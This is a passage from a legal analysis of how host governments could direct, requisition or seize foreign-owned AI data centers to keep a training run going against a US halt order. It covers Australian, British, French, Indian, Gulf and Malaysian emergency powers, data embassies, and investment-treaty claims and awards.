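1. An incident has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and it affects the availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality of a critical asset.
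2. The minister is satisfied that there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's stability, defense or national security. A declared national emergency can replace this condition.
3. He is satisfied that no existing regulatory system could deal with the incident effectively.
4. The head of the Home Affairs department applies for an authorization, and the minister personally decides whether to give it.
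5. The department then directs the company to do something, or not to do it.

For the last of these steps, the company must be unwilling or unable to take all reasonable measures itself. The direction must also be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. The minister has to show the company a draft and allow 24 hours for a reply, unless the delay would make the direction useless. If time is very short, both the application and the authorization can be oral. An authorization lasts up to 20 days, but the minister can issue a new one when it expires.

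Disobeying is an offense that carries up to two years in prison for an individual and a fine of roughly A$200,000 for a company. The fine is trivial for a developer that could lose its access to American chips by disobeying Washington, so the threat of prison for local managers probably matters more. A company that took all reasonable steps to comply has a defense. The act also protects those who comply in good faith, including employees, contractors and other companies in the same group, from lawsuits for damages. Like the British steel law, it can't protect them from prosecution in the United States.

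#### Direct intervention

Australian officials can operate a data center's equipment only in response to a cyber security incident. In 2024 Parliament extended directions to other serious incidents, but it did not extend direct intervention. The minister must also conclude that a direction would not be enough, and the prime minister and defense minister must both agree.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, then carries out the work. ASD can enter the site, copy or alter data, install programs, change how computers function, disconnect them from a network or remove them. Police can help by using reasonable force against property, but the act does not authorize force against people. ASD can also demand information and assistance from the company, which could include passwords and keys. ASD must return any computers it removes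 once it no longer needs them for the response.

These technical powers are very broad, but they may not be available in a dispute over a halt order. The act defines a cyber security incident as *unauthorized* access, modification or impairment, and an owner is normally entitled to stop its own job on its own machines, even if the government objects. The powers better fit cases where an employee sabotages the cluster or a hacker shuts it down.

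A direction could make an owner's lockout of its own machines a cyber security incident. If the department ordered the company not to lock its machines and an engineer in California locked them anyway, the minister could argue that the engineer was no longer entitled to do so. The argument is plausible, but the act has no provision on whether a direction removes an owner's authority over its own computers, so a court might reject it.

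#### Compensation and courts

If using the act results in an acquisition of property, the government must pay reasonable compensation, and the company can sue if the two can't agree on the amount. Taking physical possession may count as an acquisition even if it is temporary. In *Minister of State for the Army v Dalziel* (1944), the High Court treated the army's indefinite occupation of a Sydney parking lot as an acquisition. An order to keep a cluster running is a weaker basis for a claim, because the government might not acquire any property.

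Australia's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* exempted decisions about serious incidents from the usual statute on judicial review. The High Court can still review whether a minister acted within his powers, because the constitution gives it that jurisdiction. A company that thought the minister had misread "incident" or "unauthorized" could go to court, though it might have to comply with the decision in the meantime.

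### Britain and France

The UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is much less specific than the Australian law. It allows the government to make temporary emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an act of Parliament could. They can let ministers give directions, even orally, and can provide for the "requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)."

TheyWorkForYou's record of the committee debate, *New clause 3*, shows that an opposition MP tried to add a right to compensation. Parliament passed the act without it. An owner who received nothing could still bring a human rights case, because whoever makes the regulations must declare that they are proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. The UK Government's official notes add that whoever makes the regulations must consider the importance of keeping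 Parliament and the higher courts able to deal with challenges.

A minister would find it harder to show that there is an emergency. The act requires a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or terrorism that seriously threatens security. Disruption to communications, energy supplies or health services can count as damage to human welfare. Ending a training run would not cause such harm, but suddenly losing computing that hospitals used every day might. There must also be an urgent need for new rules because existing laws are inadequate. The regulations last at most 30 days, and lapse sooner unless Parliament approves them within seven days.

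In a review of the act, the UK Government (2022) described these powers as special legislation for "the most serious of emergencies." Ministers did not use them even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gives operators more government support during cyberattacks and outages, but it does not empower ministers to requisition a site or operate its machines. If they wanted to take over a data center, they would probably ask Parliament for a new law, as they did with British Steel.

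France already has broader powers. Parliament rewrote the requisition rules in the defense code in 2023. By decree of the Council of Ministers, the government can now requisition any person, property or service it needs to respond to a current or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, the protection of the population, or the country's territory or institutions. The rules do not name data centers, but they can cover a data center's building, its chips and the work of its technicians.

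French ministers used an earlier requisition power against Dresser France in 1982. The modern equivalent would be an order to a foreign company's French subsidiary to keep providing computing, to the extent that the subsidiary's own staff could access the machines.

The French state must compensate owners for a requisition. The administrative courts can review the decree, and can rule within 48 hours if a company shows an obvious and serious violation of a fundamental freedom, such as the right to property. French officials would therefore have to defend their claim about the training run almost immediately. They could do so convincingly if the government had bought computing for its armed forces, but not if it only wanted a share in a foreign company's next model.

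### India's power over networks

Section 20 of India's *Telecommunications Act, 2023* is closer to a seizure power. During a public emergency, or in the interest of public safety, the central government, a state government or a specially authorized officer can take temporary possession of a telecommunications service or network. The power took effect on June 26, 2024, as the Lokmat Times (2024) reported.

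Possession is a stronger power than a direction because the government takes over the network itself. But section 20 applies only to an "authorised entity," meaning a company with official permission to provide telecommunications. An AI company that processes data in a building is not providing telecommunications just because cables connect the building to the internet, so the section probably does not cover the chips or the training cluster inside.

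The government's emergency powers cover the carriers whose cables serve the site. By taking over those connections, the government could cut the American parent off from the cluster, perhaps before anyone in California sent a command to stop the run. That would protect the run only if the machines could work without their remote control plane. If they regularly needed permission from outside, cutting the connection would itself stop the run.

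Section 21 gives the central government further powers over telecommunications in war or for national security, including the power to take over their management. It has the same gap, because it covers telecommunications, not computing in general.

Section 20 does not provide for compensation. Under the Indian constitution, nobody may be deprived of property except by authority of law, and the Supreme Court has treated fair compensation as part of that protection. Companies can challenge an order directly in a state's High Court. To take the cluster itself, the government would need a different statute, such as the Disaster Management Act of 2005. That Act lets it requisition premises and other resources for disaster relief in return for payment, but a halted training run is not a disaster in the Act's sense.

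### The Gulf states and Malaysia

The United Arab Emirates' constitution allows the state to take private property only for the public benefit, under a law and with just compensation. This limits expropriation more clearly than it limits a brief administrative takeover. The government may not need to do either at Stargate UAE, because it has influence over the Emirati companies that build and power the site.

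Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of 1992 also promises fair compensation when the state takes property in the public interest. But Article 62 lets the king take urgent measures against a danger to the kingdom's safety, territory, people or interests, or to the work of state institutions. It doesn't list the measures, mention compensation or set a time limit. The word "interests" could cover a computing project on which the kingdom had spent billions of dollars. A Saudi court is very unlikely to overrule the king's judgment that such a danger exists, so a foreign company would have little domestic protection in a crisis.

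Malaysia, which has attracted many data centers to the southern state of Johor, has used a more explicit power. In January 2021 the king declared an emergency over COVID-19 on the prime minister's advice. An ordinance issued under it allowed the authorities to take temporary possession of land, buildings and movable property, and to demand the use of resources. Officials decided how much compensation to pay, and owners could not challenge the amount in court.

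That ordinance is no longer in force, but Article 150 of Malaysia's constitution allows a new one after another declaration of emergency. The article lets emergency laws override most constitutional rights, including the right to adequate compensation, and it largely prevents courts from reviewing the declaration. Using these powers on a data center would require a political decision to declare another emergency, but the government could base the new ordinance on the recent one.

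Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024, a more ordinary tool, covers critical information infrastructure in several sectors, including digital services. It allows the head of the national cyber security agency to direct an operator's response to a cyber incident. Like Australia's power of direct intervention, it is much better suited to responding to an attack on a data center than to an owner's decision to stop a job.

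The table compares the main power in each country. Only Australia's law covers data processing by name.

| Country | Who can act | Trigger | What officials can do | Compensation | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Home affairs minister, and two more ministers for intervention | Serious incident affecting a critical asset | Give directions, or operate machines after a cyber incident | Reasonable amount if the state acquires property | High Court review remains |
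| Britain | Government, with Parliament's approval within seven days | Serious emergency that existing law cannot handle | Whatever the regulations allow, including requisition | Optional in the act, subject to human rights law | Full review |
| France | Council of Ministers | Threat to essential activities, population, territory or institutions | Requisition people, property and services | Required | Administrative courts, within 48 hours in urgent cases |
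| India | Central or state government | Public emergency or public safety | Possess telecommunications networks | Not in section 20 | High Courts |
| UAE | Government, under a specific law | Public benefit | Take property | Required | Local courts |
| Saudi Arabia | King | Danger to the kingdom or its interests | Take unspecified urgent measures | Not mentioned in Article 62 | Little practical review |
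| Malaysia | King, on the government's advice | Declared emergency | Possess property and demand resources, as in 2021 | Set by officials in 2021 | Largely excluded |

These are the limits in domestic law. Investment treaties may add others, mainly on compensation.

### Data embassies

A host government can also promise in advance not to use its powers. In a data embassy, one state stores its data in another, and the host agrees to treat the site somewhat like diplomatic premises.

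Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017. It keeps copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg data center so that its government can keep working after an invasion or a major cyberattack. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the site without permission, and the equipment and data there are immune from search and requisition. Estonia needed a treaty because it was unclear whether the ordinary law on embassies, written for diplomats and their offices, would protect servers.

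The agreement protects a state's own data. A private company cannot get the same immunity by signing a lease, so an American company running a training cluster in Luxembourg would be subject to local law like any other business.

Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to companies. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of protected site:

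- A private hub is for a foreign government's own use and would have privileges similar to an embassy's.
- A company runs an extended hub under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign government whose law applies there.
- In a virtual hub, a private provider hosts customers' content, and the law of an approved foreign state governs that content.

An American training cluster might qualify as an extended hub if Washington and Riyadh agreed to it. A virtual hub would be easier for a company to set up but would protect less. The draft deals with customers' content and would let the foreign state's authorities issue binding orders about it. It is unclear whether an order to stop a computation would count as such an order. If it did, Saudi Arabia would effectively have agreed to let a halt order apply on its territory, which is the opposite of what a host would want in this dispute.

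The document is a draft. It gives companies no rights unless the government adopts it, and the final version could differ on these points.

#### How firm the promise would be

A treaty is the stronger promise. If Luxembourg searched the servers it hosts for Estonia under a treaty, it would violate international law and give other governments a reason to doubt its commitments. Luxembourg also relies on other governments to respect its own embassies. But treaties usually let either side withdraw after a notice period, so a company would want that period to be longer than its training runs.

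A promise in domestic law is weaker because the state that made it can repeal it. The Saudi king can issue and amend laws by royal decree, and he could still invoke Article 62 of the Basic Law in an emergency. The restraints on him are mostly commercial. A country that wants to sell secure hosting to foreign governments and companies would lose much of that business the first time it broke into a protected site. That prospect could be enough to deter it in an ordinary dispute about money or data. It is a weaker deterrent when a government believes that the model inside is vital to its security, because losing future customers might then seem less important.

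A data embassy buys its electricity from a local utility, so the host government could put pressure on it without breaking a promise not to enter. Immunity from search is therefore of limited use without an equally firm promise to keep the power on.

### What a minister could order by Tuesday

Suppose an American company trains its own model in a cluster near Sydney, which it holds through an Australian subsidiary. The subsidiary also rents some of the machines to an Australian bank. A halt order arrives, but the Australian government has helped pay for the project and wants the training run to continue.

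The minister's first problem is that the cluster is mainly for training, so it is not automatically classed as critical. He could propose to declare it critical and give the company a few hours to respond. But he would have to claim that publicizing the site's status would be dangerous, which would be hard to believe if newspapers were already covering it widely.

The minister could also gain power over the cluster through the bank's systems at the same site. Once an incident affects a critical asset, such as a major bank's computer systems, the minister can authorize directions about other assets in the covered sectors, even if they are not critical themselves. If stopping the cluster would also interrupt the bank's systems, these powers could extend to the whole site. This argument fails if the company can stop the training run without interrupting the bank's systems.

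He must then find a material risk of serious harm to Australia. The loss of banking services might qualify, but the loss of a future AI model probably would not, unless the armed forces depended on it. This is the weakest step in the case and the one where a court would most likely stop him.

If he gets past it, the procedure is fast. The head of the department can apply by telephone on Monday afternoon. The minister can skip the 24-hour consultation, because the company could use the time to stop the run, and approve the direction orally that evening. By Tuesday morning, the direction could require the subsidiary to keep the power and cooling on, preserve every checkpoint and not delete or lock anything. It could also tell local staff to block remote shutdown commands, if they have the access.

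The minister could give a similar order to the American parent company, since the act applies outside Australia. But the Australian fine is so small that the parent would almost certainly still obey the US government.

If the parent company has already stopped the run by then, the minister can order the subsidiary to restart it only if a restart is technically feasible. A subsidiary without the keys or the control plane can't restart the run, so he could not lawfully order it to. He could still have the checkpoints preserved, which would keep a later restart possible.

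Sending in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) on Tuesday would be harder to justify. The minister would need the agreement of the prime minister and the defense minister, and would have to show that someone had interfered with the machines without authority. The parent company could dispute that strongly if it had stopped its own run on Monday, before any Australian direction existed, but less strongly if it had locked the site on Tuesday in defiance of one. If the minister succeeded, ASD could enter, copy the stored data and try to restore the system, but it could not read encrypted checkpoints until someone supplied the keys.

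The act would not let the minister transfer the chips to the state or give them to an Australian developer. Those steps would go beyond responding to an incident and would require a new law. However, if the Australian government shared Washington's fears about the model and the company refused to stop, the minister could use the same procedure to direct the subsidiary to shut the run down by switching off the power.

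## What investment treaties protect

An American company that loses a data center to a foreign government may be able to bring an arbitration claim under an investment treaty. But the United States has no such treaty with several countries where American companies are building very large clusters, and a tribunal usually takes years to decide a case.

### Which hosts have a treaty with the United States

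UNCTAD's *United States of America* lists 39 American BITs in force as of March 2026, mostly with developing countries and former communist states. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Investment Agreements (IIAs)* reported that BITs and trade agreements together covered only 21% of American direct investment abroad at the end of 2013. Coverage has probably not grown much since, because the only new agreement with an investment chapter to take effect is the USMCA, which replaced an older trade agreement with Canada and Mexico.

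AI companies have invested heavily in countries that have no investment treaty with the United States. *AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that advertises its services to investors, cites Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in the UAE, xAI's plan for a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia and Google's $15 billion AI hub in India. None of these countries has a bilateral investment treaty with the United States or a US trade agreement that provides for investor arbitration.

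The table covers countries where American companies operate or plan large data centers. UNCTAD's list leaves out friendship, commerce and navigation (FCN) treaties, which the United States still has in force with Japan and much of Western Europe.

| Host | Main treaty in force with the US (year signed) | Can an American investor bring its own claim? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | None | No |
| Saudi Arabia | None that protects investments | No |
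| Bahrain | BIT (1999) | Yes |
| India | None | No |
| Malaysia | None | No |
| Singapore | Trade agreement (2003) | Yes |
| South Korea | Trade agreement (2007) | Yes |
| Japan | FCN treaty (1953) | No |
| Australia | Trade agreement (2004) | No |
| Britain | None of the modern kind | No |
| Ireland | FCN treaty (1950) | No |
| Germany | FCN treaty (1954) | No |
| Netherlands | FCN treaty (1956) | No |
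| France | Establishment convention, similar to an FCN treaty (1959) | No |
| Poland | BIT (1990) | Yes |
| Canada | USMCA (2018) | No |
| Mexico | USMCA (2018) | Yes, on limited grounds |
| Chile | Trade agreement (2003) | Yes |
| Brazil | None that protects investments | No |

A trade agreement with an investment chapter doesn't always let investors sue. The U.S.-Australia agreement protects American investments but leaves disputes to the two governments. *U.S. International Investment Agreements (IIAs)* (2022) notes that the USMCA keeps many of the older protections but cuts back investors' right to enforce them. American investors can't use it to bring arbitration claims against Canada. Against Mexico, most can bring claims only for discrimination or direct expropriation. If Mexico put a manager in charge of an American data center but left title with the owner, it might avoid arbitration,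 because that would at most be an indirect expropriation.

A company's legal protection can therefore depend heavily on where in a region its cluster is located. A company could take the host government to arbitration over a site in Bahrain, but over a site in Abu Dhabi it would need another treaty or a contract to rely on. Russia and the United States signed a bilateral investment treaty in 1992, but it never took effect, so the American owners of seized Russian businesses can't use it.

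Without a treaty, a company can ask for an arbitration clause in its contract with the host government or a state-owned partner. That might suit the operators at Stargate UAE, whose main asset is probably a contract. But a contract with G42 would bind G42, so the operators might have no claim against the UAE itself if the government ordered G42 to shut them out.

### Claims through a third country

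A company can sometimes use another country's treaty by owning its data center through a subsidiary in that country. For example, Britain and the UAE have had an investment treaty in force since 1993, so an American company could hold its Emirati business through a British subsidiary. Lawyers consider this legitimate if the company does it early enough.

American investors in Devas, an Indian satellite communications company, used this method by holding their shares through companies in Mauritius. After the Indian government annulled Devas' main contract in 2011, those companies brought a claim under the India-Mauritius BIT. India has since terminated that treaty and most of its other older BITs, so a company building in India today would have fewer options.

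Many treaties contain a denial-of-benefits clause to exclude shell companies. Under a typical clause, the host may refuse protection to a company that does no substantial business in the other treaty country and is owned by investors from elsewhere. A mailbox in that country would not count as substantial business, but an office with a few employees and real management duties might.

Quinn Emanuel warns that tribunals may also treat a restructuring as an abuse of process if the dispute was already foreseeable. Philip Morris lost a case against Australia for this reason in 2015. It had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong affiliate after the government announced plans for plain cigarette packaging. An AI company that waited to restructure until politicians were openly discussing halt orders could have the same problem.

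Investing through a holding company in another country also works badly inside the European Union. EU courts have become hostile to arbitration claims that investors from one member state bring against another, so a Dutch holding company offers little protection for a site in Germany or France. A British or Swiss company might do better, but only if its country has a suitable treaty with the host state.

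The company also needs an investment that the treaty protects. Depending on the treaty, this can include shares, leases, loans, permits and contractual rights, according to Quinn Emanuel. In large projects, separate subsidiaries often own the land, the chips and the operating contracts, and each may need to qualify for treaty protection separately. If the subsidiary that owns the chips isn't covered, the company would recover relatively little by claiming for the building alone.

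### When a government may take property

Investment treaties allow expropriation under certain conditions. The 2012 US model bilateral investment treaty, which American negotiators use as a template, requires the government to act for a public purpose, avoid discrimination, follow due process, and promptly pay compensation equal to the property's fair market value immediately before the taking.

A host that seized a cluster to keep hospitals online would have a plausible public purpose, but one that held it as a bargaining asset would have more trouble showing a purpose other than pressure on Washington. Taking only American sites might also be discriminatory. But most governments would probably fail the compensation condition first, since few would pay billions of dollars promptly during a crisis.

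The harder issue is whether temporary control counts as a taking. Treaties rarely set a minimum duration. Tribunals look at how much control the owner lost, for how long, and whether the owner could realistically expect to get the property back.

#### Iran's temporary managers

The best precedents come from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments set up in The Hague in 1981 as part of the agreement that freed the American hostages held in Tehran. After its revolution, Iran had appointed temporary managers to run many companies whose foreign owners or staff had left.

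Starrett Housing, an American company, was building apartments near Tehran. Its American staff left during the revolution, and work slowed. In January 1980 Iran's housing ministry appointed a temporary manager for Starrett's Iranian subsidiary. Iran argued that it had taken nothing and had even asked Starrett to come back and finish the project.

In 1983 the tribunal ruled that Iran had taken Starrett's property, although title had not changed hands. It considered the invitation to return inadequate because the right to manage a project includes choosing its managers, supervisors and subcontractors. But it refused to date the taking from the earlier upheaval, holding that foreign investors accept the risk of strikes, disorder and even revolution, and that losses from these are not necessarily a taking by the state.

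The reasoning in *Starrett* applies quite well to an AI cluster. If a host appointed a manager and invited the American engineers to continue the run under his supervision, the invitation would not be a strong defense.

The second case concerned Tippetts, Abbett, McCarthy, Stratton, an American engineering firm that owned half of a partnership working on Tehran's new airport. In July 1979 the government appointed a manager who began making decisions without consulting the Americans. The Americans later regained some influence, but the partnership stopped answering their letters after militants seized the US embassy that November.

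The tribunal ruled in 1984 that a government that assumes control of property has taken it if the owner loses fundamental rights of ownership and the loss is "not merely ephemeral." Assuming control does not automatically amount to a taking. The government's intent matters less than the effect on the owner. The tribunal dated the taking to March 1, 1980, about seven months after the appointment, and awarded the firm roughly $5.6 million.

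A later case suggests that a seizure lasting a year is long enough to count as expropriation if the host physically excludes the investor. In 1991 a state-owned Egyptian company forcibly seized two hotels that it had leased to Wena, a British company, and kept them for about a year. Wena brought a claim under the bilateral investment treaty between Britain and Egypt, and in 2000 a tribunal held that Egypt had expropriated Wena's investment, even though Wena had got the hotels back.

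The governments in these cases were hostile or had let an unlawful seizure continue. A host that published a fixed end date, preserved the equipment and let the owner appeal would have a better defense, as Italy had.

### How the United States lost the Palermo case

Raytheon and one of its subsidiaries owned all of ELSI, an Italian company whose factory in Palermo made electronic components, including X-ray and cathode-ray tubes, and employed almost 900 people in 1967. The International Court of Justice's *Elettronica Sicula S.p.A. (ELSI) (United States of America v. Italy)* (1989) describes how the owners lost control of the factory.

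ELSI was in serious financial trouble. It had never paid a dividend, and Raytheon spent about a year meeting with officials and companies without finding an Italian partner for it. On March 7, 1968, Raytheon refused to put in more capital. ELSI's board stopped production nine days later and mailed dismissal letters on March 29. Raytheon intended to sell the business in an orderly way and pay the creditors from the proceeds. It valued ELSI's assets at 18.6 billion lire on the company's books and at least 10.8 billion in a quick sale. ELSI owed about 13.1 billion.

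On April 1 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned the factory and its equipment for six months under an 1865 law. His order cited the 1,000 families losing their income, the damage to a district hit by earthquakes in January, the risk of public disorder, and newspaper accusations that the authorities were indifferent.

The mayor asked ELSI's managing director to run the factory. He refused, but another director accepted. Workers occupied the building. The two governments later disagreed about how much work took place there, but Italy produced evidence that the workers had finished some orders, including work for NATO's Hawk missile program.

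Meanwhile, Sicily's president told Raytheon that nobody in Italy would buy the factory and that the requisition would last at least until the courts resolved the matter. ELSI filed for bankruptcy on April 26. In its petition, the company blamed the requisition, which had taken away its control of the factory and a source of cash.

The requisition lapsed in October, but ELSI no longer controlled its assets. Three auctions attracted no bids. In July 1969 ELTEL, a subsidiary of Italy's state industrial holding company, bought the factory and supplies for about 4 billion lire. The prefect of Palermo, who heard appeals against the mayor's decisions, took 16 months to rule and annulled the requisition six weeks after the sale.

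An Italian appeal court eventually awarded the bankrupt company, ELSI, about 114 million lire for the lost use of its factory. The court calculated this as if it were rent, at 5% of the assets' value per year for half a year. The money went to ELSI's creditors. Raytheon received nothing as a shareholder and had to pay banks almost 5.8 billion lire for loans it had guaranteed.

#### Why the judges ruled for Italy

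Raytheon had to rely on the US government because the 1948 treaty between Italy and the United States was a friendship, commerce and navigation (FCN) treaty, under which only governments could bring international claims. The US government presented a diplomatic claim in 1974, Italy refused it in 1978, and the United States took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1987, asking for $12.7 million plus interest. In July 1989, more than 21 years after the requisition, a five-judge chamber of the court rejected the claim by four votes to one.

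The treaty gave American investors a right to "control and manage" their Italian companies. The International Court of Justice accepted that a requisition normally removes an important part of that right, and that Italian authorities had found this one unlawful. But it held that the United States had not proved that the requisition caused Raytheon's loss. ELSI was already insolvent or close to it, and the court doubted that its plan for an orderly sale would have worked, because the plan depended on cooperative banks, willing buyers and a calm workforce.

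The judges rejected the expropriation claim for a similar reason. The requisition had a time limit and ELSI could appeal, so it wasn't a taking unless it significantly deprived the owners of their interest in the factory. They said the requisition might have done that if ELSI had been solvent, the mayor had extended the order and the appeal had been slow, but ELSI went bankrupt within weeks.

The treaty also prohibited "arbitrary" acts, but the judges found that the mayor's order was not arbitrary. They defined the term as "a wilful disregard of due process of law" that shocks or at least surprises a lawyer's sense of propriety. An act can be illegal under local law without being arbitrary in this sense. The mayor had tried to deal with a real local problem, under a legal system that allowed appeals.

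Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented. He pointed out that Raytheon had ample resources and could have kept ELSI solvent while it sold the assets. In his view, uncertainty about the sale affected how much Italy owed, not whether it had violated the treaty. He also considered the order arbitrary, partly because the prefect had found that the order could not restart the factory and the mayor had never paid the promised compensation.

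Schwebel's argument about uncertainty is persuasive, because an owner can have a right to sell its property even if nobody knows what price it would get. But the majority's approach would help a host government today.

#### From the factory to a data center

Italy's main defense would be weaker against a large AI company, because a solvent owner could keep paying its staff and electricity bills and would have a better chance of showing that the seizure caused the loss of the site. If the host state extended its order and its courts delayed an appeal, the company could cite the judges' own example of a possible taking.

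The host could still make a similar argument about causation, based on the halt order instead of the insolvency. It could say that the seizure caused the owner no loss because Washington had already stopped the owner from using the cluster. This argument works only for the period and the jobs that the halt order covered. A company forbidden to train one model could still have rented out the chips, used them for other work or sold them.

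The part of the ruling more useful to a host state is that a six-month requisition with a right of appeal did not by itself amount to a taking. Many training runs take less than six months. A government that wanted only to finish a run could issue a similar order, return the site afterwards and argue that it had borrowed the property.

BITs usually have broader protections than the 1948 treaty, including a promise of "fair and equitable treatment," which a temporary measure can break even if it isn't an expropriation. In *Windstream v. Canada*, a Quinn Emanuel guide reports, a tribunal awarded an American wind power company 25.2 million Canadian dollars after Ontario imposed a moratorium and left the company's legal position unresolved. A state can also be liable even when it acts in response to public protest. The guide cites *Bear Creek v. Peru*, in which a tribunal found an indirect expropriation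 after Peru responded to local unrest by revoking a decree that a silver mine depended on.

### Security exceptions

A host government that takes over an AI cluster will almost certainly say it acted for national security. Many treaties make an exception for measures a state needs to protect its "essential security interests." If the exception applies, the host may owe nothing under the treaty.

The treaty's wording determines how far a tribunal can examine this defense. If the treaty excuses measures that are "necessary," the tribunal can judge whether they were. Some treaties instead have what lawyers call self-judging clauses, which excuse measures that the state itself "considers necessary." A tribunal may still ask whether the government invoked such a clause in good faith, but it has much less room to disagree with the government about whether the measures were necessary.

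Argentina's economic collapse in 2001 tested a security exception that tribunals could review. The government froze gas tariffs and converted them from dollars to devalued pesos, which hurt American investors in Argentine gas companies. Argentina's investment treaty with the United States excused measures necessary for public order or essential security, and Argentina argued that it alone could decide what was necessary. Tribunals rejected that argument but disagreed about whether the crisis was severe enough to excuse the measures. In *CMS* (2005), the tribunal found that it was not and awarded the investor about $133 million. In *LG&E* (2006), a different tribunal excused the measures for almost 17 months and ordered Argentina to pay about $57 million for losses outside that period.

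Two tribunals also disagreed over the Devas contract. India annulled it, saying it needed the satellite spectrum for its armed forces and other public uses. In the Mauritian companies' case, a majority of the tribunal accepted this defense for the 60% of the spectrum reserved for the military, and found that India had expropriated the rest. Deutsche Telekom, a German shareholder in Devas, brought its own case under another treaty. That tribunal held that India had not shown that it needed to annul the contract for security, and found that India had treated the company unfairly.

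A host that used part of a seized cluster for its army and part for a commercial model might therefore owe compensation only for the commercial part. Documenting the military need before the seizure would help its defense. India had mixed several purposes, which gave both tribunals a reason to look more closely.

The more recent American treaties favor the host. The agreements with South Korea, Singapore, Chile and Mexico use the self-judging form of the security exception. The South Korean agreement also requires a tribunal to find that the exception applies if a government invokes it in an arbitration. The right to arbitration in the table therefore gives investors little protection if the Korean government is willing to say that the seizure was a security measure. The older BITs with Bahrain and Poland lack the self-judging words, so a tribunal could probably examine the host government's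 reasons. The International Court of Justice has also reviewed security defenses under FCN treaties.

The United States negotiated self-judging clauses partly to preserve its own freedom to restrict foreign investment. In this dispute, the clauses would help the host state defend itself against claims by American companies.

Few rulings concern digital infrastructure. Huawei sued Sweden in 2022 over its exclusion from the country's 5G networks on security grounds, and the case was still pending when Quinn Emanuel wrote its guide. Sweden did not seize anything, but a decision would show how one tribunal treats a government's security claims about equipment it distrusts.

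### If the company stopped because Washington told it to

An owner does not lose its treaty rights simply because it obeyed its own government. Starrett won its claim even though its staff had left and its project had stalled. Most treaties also protect companies with unpopular motives, as long as their investment was legal.

Obeying US orders could still weaken the company's claim. As the Sensor case showed, host courts might not excuse a company for breaking a contract in order to obey Washington. If the company had promised the host computing time and withheld it on US orders, a tribunal might reduce the award because the company had contributed to the dispute. In *Occidental v. Ecuador* (2012), a tribunal cut an oil company's damages by 25% because the company had transferred part of its rights without the required approval.

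How the company stopped service would also matter. A tribunal would probably find a takeover more proportionate if the company had cut off hospitals than if it had only paused one job.

Compensation normally depends on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. If the owner has locked the chips, the host might argue that it owes little because it can't use them. That argument is weak, because the chips were worth their full market price to an owner who had the keys.

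The American company would therefore have a weaker claim for profits lost during the halt than for the equipment itself. Under an FCN treaty, only the US government could bring the case. That would help the company, because the government would have an obvious interest in defending a company that followed its order. But the government would also control the claim and could drop it in return for something unrelated.

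### Money, and seldom the building

Tribunals usually award money. Under the US model BIT, a tribunal can order the return of property, but the host state may pay damages instead. Courts abroad also give investors little help in regaining possession. Many of these cases are administered by the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. Its convention requires member states to enforce the financial part of an award as if their own courts had made it, but does not require them to enforce an order to hand back a building.

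American treaties are particularly restrictive about the help a tribunal can give an owner before the final award. The US model BIT allows a tribunal to protect evidence or preserve a party's rights during the case, but does not allow it to suspend the disputed measure. A tribunal therefore could not order the host's manager to leave, though it could perhaps tell the host not to destroy records.

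#### Whether governments pay

ICSID (2024) examined 253 awards with payment obligations that its tribunals had issued by the end of 2021. It obtained information on 231, including 151 that granted damages. In 66% of those 151, the losing side paid voluntarily or settled. Another 31% went to enforcement proceedings, and in 3% the winner had not pursued enforcement.

ICSID also reports a 97% success rate, which excludes awards whose enforcement was pending or had an unknown result. On the same basis, about 90% ended in voluntary payment or a settlement, according to Quinn Emanuel. These percentages imply that roughly 40 of the 151 awards had no known final outcome. Across all 151, winners had been paid or had settled in only about 70%. Some of the remaining winners may have collected since.

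ICSID counted an award as satisfied if the winner said it was, even if the government made only a partial payment or settled at a discount. The figures are still fairly good evidence that most governments eventually pay something. They are weaker evidence about what governments would do in a crisis between allies or rivals, because most of the cases concerned ordinary commercial disputes.

*Compliance with ISDS Awards* (Chernykh, Langford and colleagues, 2022) challenges the common assumption that states generally comply with awards, citing several newer studies that found more refusals and delays. A 2023 survey cited by Quinn Emanuel found that the number of unpaid awards among the most frequently sued states had almost doubled in a year. Venezuela, Spain, Russia and Ukraine had the worst records. Spain had 15 unpaid awards, worth at least $1.3 billion, so non-payment is not limited to poor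 or isolated countries.

If a government refuses to pay, the company has to find property that a court can seize. Embassies and other official property are generally immune, but commercial property may not be. Franz Sedelmayer, a German investor, spent more than a decade pursuing Russian assets in several countries and recovered only part of his award. Awards against Iran were easier to collect because Iran had agreed to pay American winners from a special account, which began with $1 billion of its frozen money. Without frozen assets or another source of pressure, an award against a host determined not to pay could go unpaid for a long time.

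Rich host states with a reputation to protect have paid foreign investors large sums. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, claimed €4.3 billion over Germany's decision to close nuclear plants early. In 2021, nine years after the case began, Germany agreed to pay €1.425 billion, about a third of the claim.

#### How long a case takes

Five ICSID cases in Quinn Emanuel's guide took between about three and more than eight years to reach an award, with a median of roughly five. The firm chose these cases to illustrate legal points, so they aren't a random sample, but five years is a reasonable planning figure.

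The award may not end the dispute, because a losing government can ask another panel to annul it. ICSID reports that panels had annulled only 5% of awards by the end of 2023, so a request is more useful for delay than for overturning the award. In one of the Spanish renewable energy cases, investors won €101 million in June 2018. Spain's annulment request failed three years later, and the investors were still defending the award in English courts in 2024.

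### What a seized cluster might be worth in court

A simple example shows how fast depreciation affects a claim. It rests on these assumptions:

- The company spent $4 billion on chips and other computing equipment, and $1 billion on the land, building, power and cooling.
- The host seizes the site one year after it opens.
- The equipment loses 30% of its value every year, while the rest keeps its value.
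- A tribunal decides the case five years after the seizure and adds simple interest of 5% a year.

At the time of the seizure, the equipment is worth $2.8 billion and the whole site $3.8 billion. How the owner fares depends heavily on what the host state does next.

| Outcome | What the owner receives |
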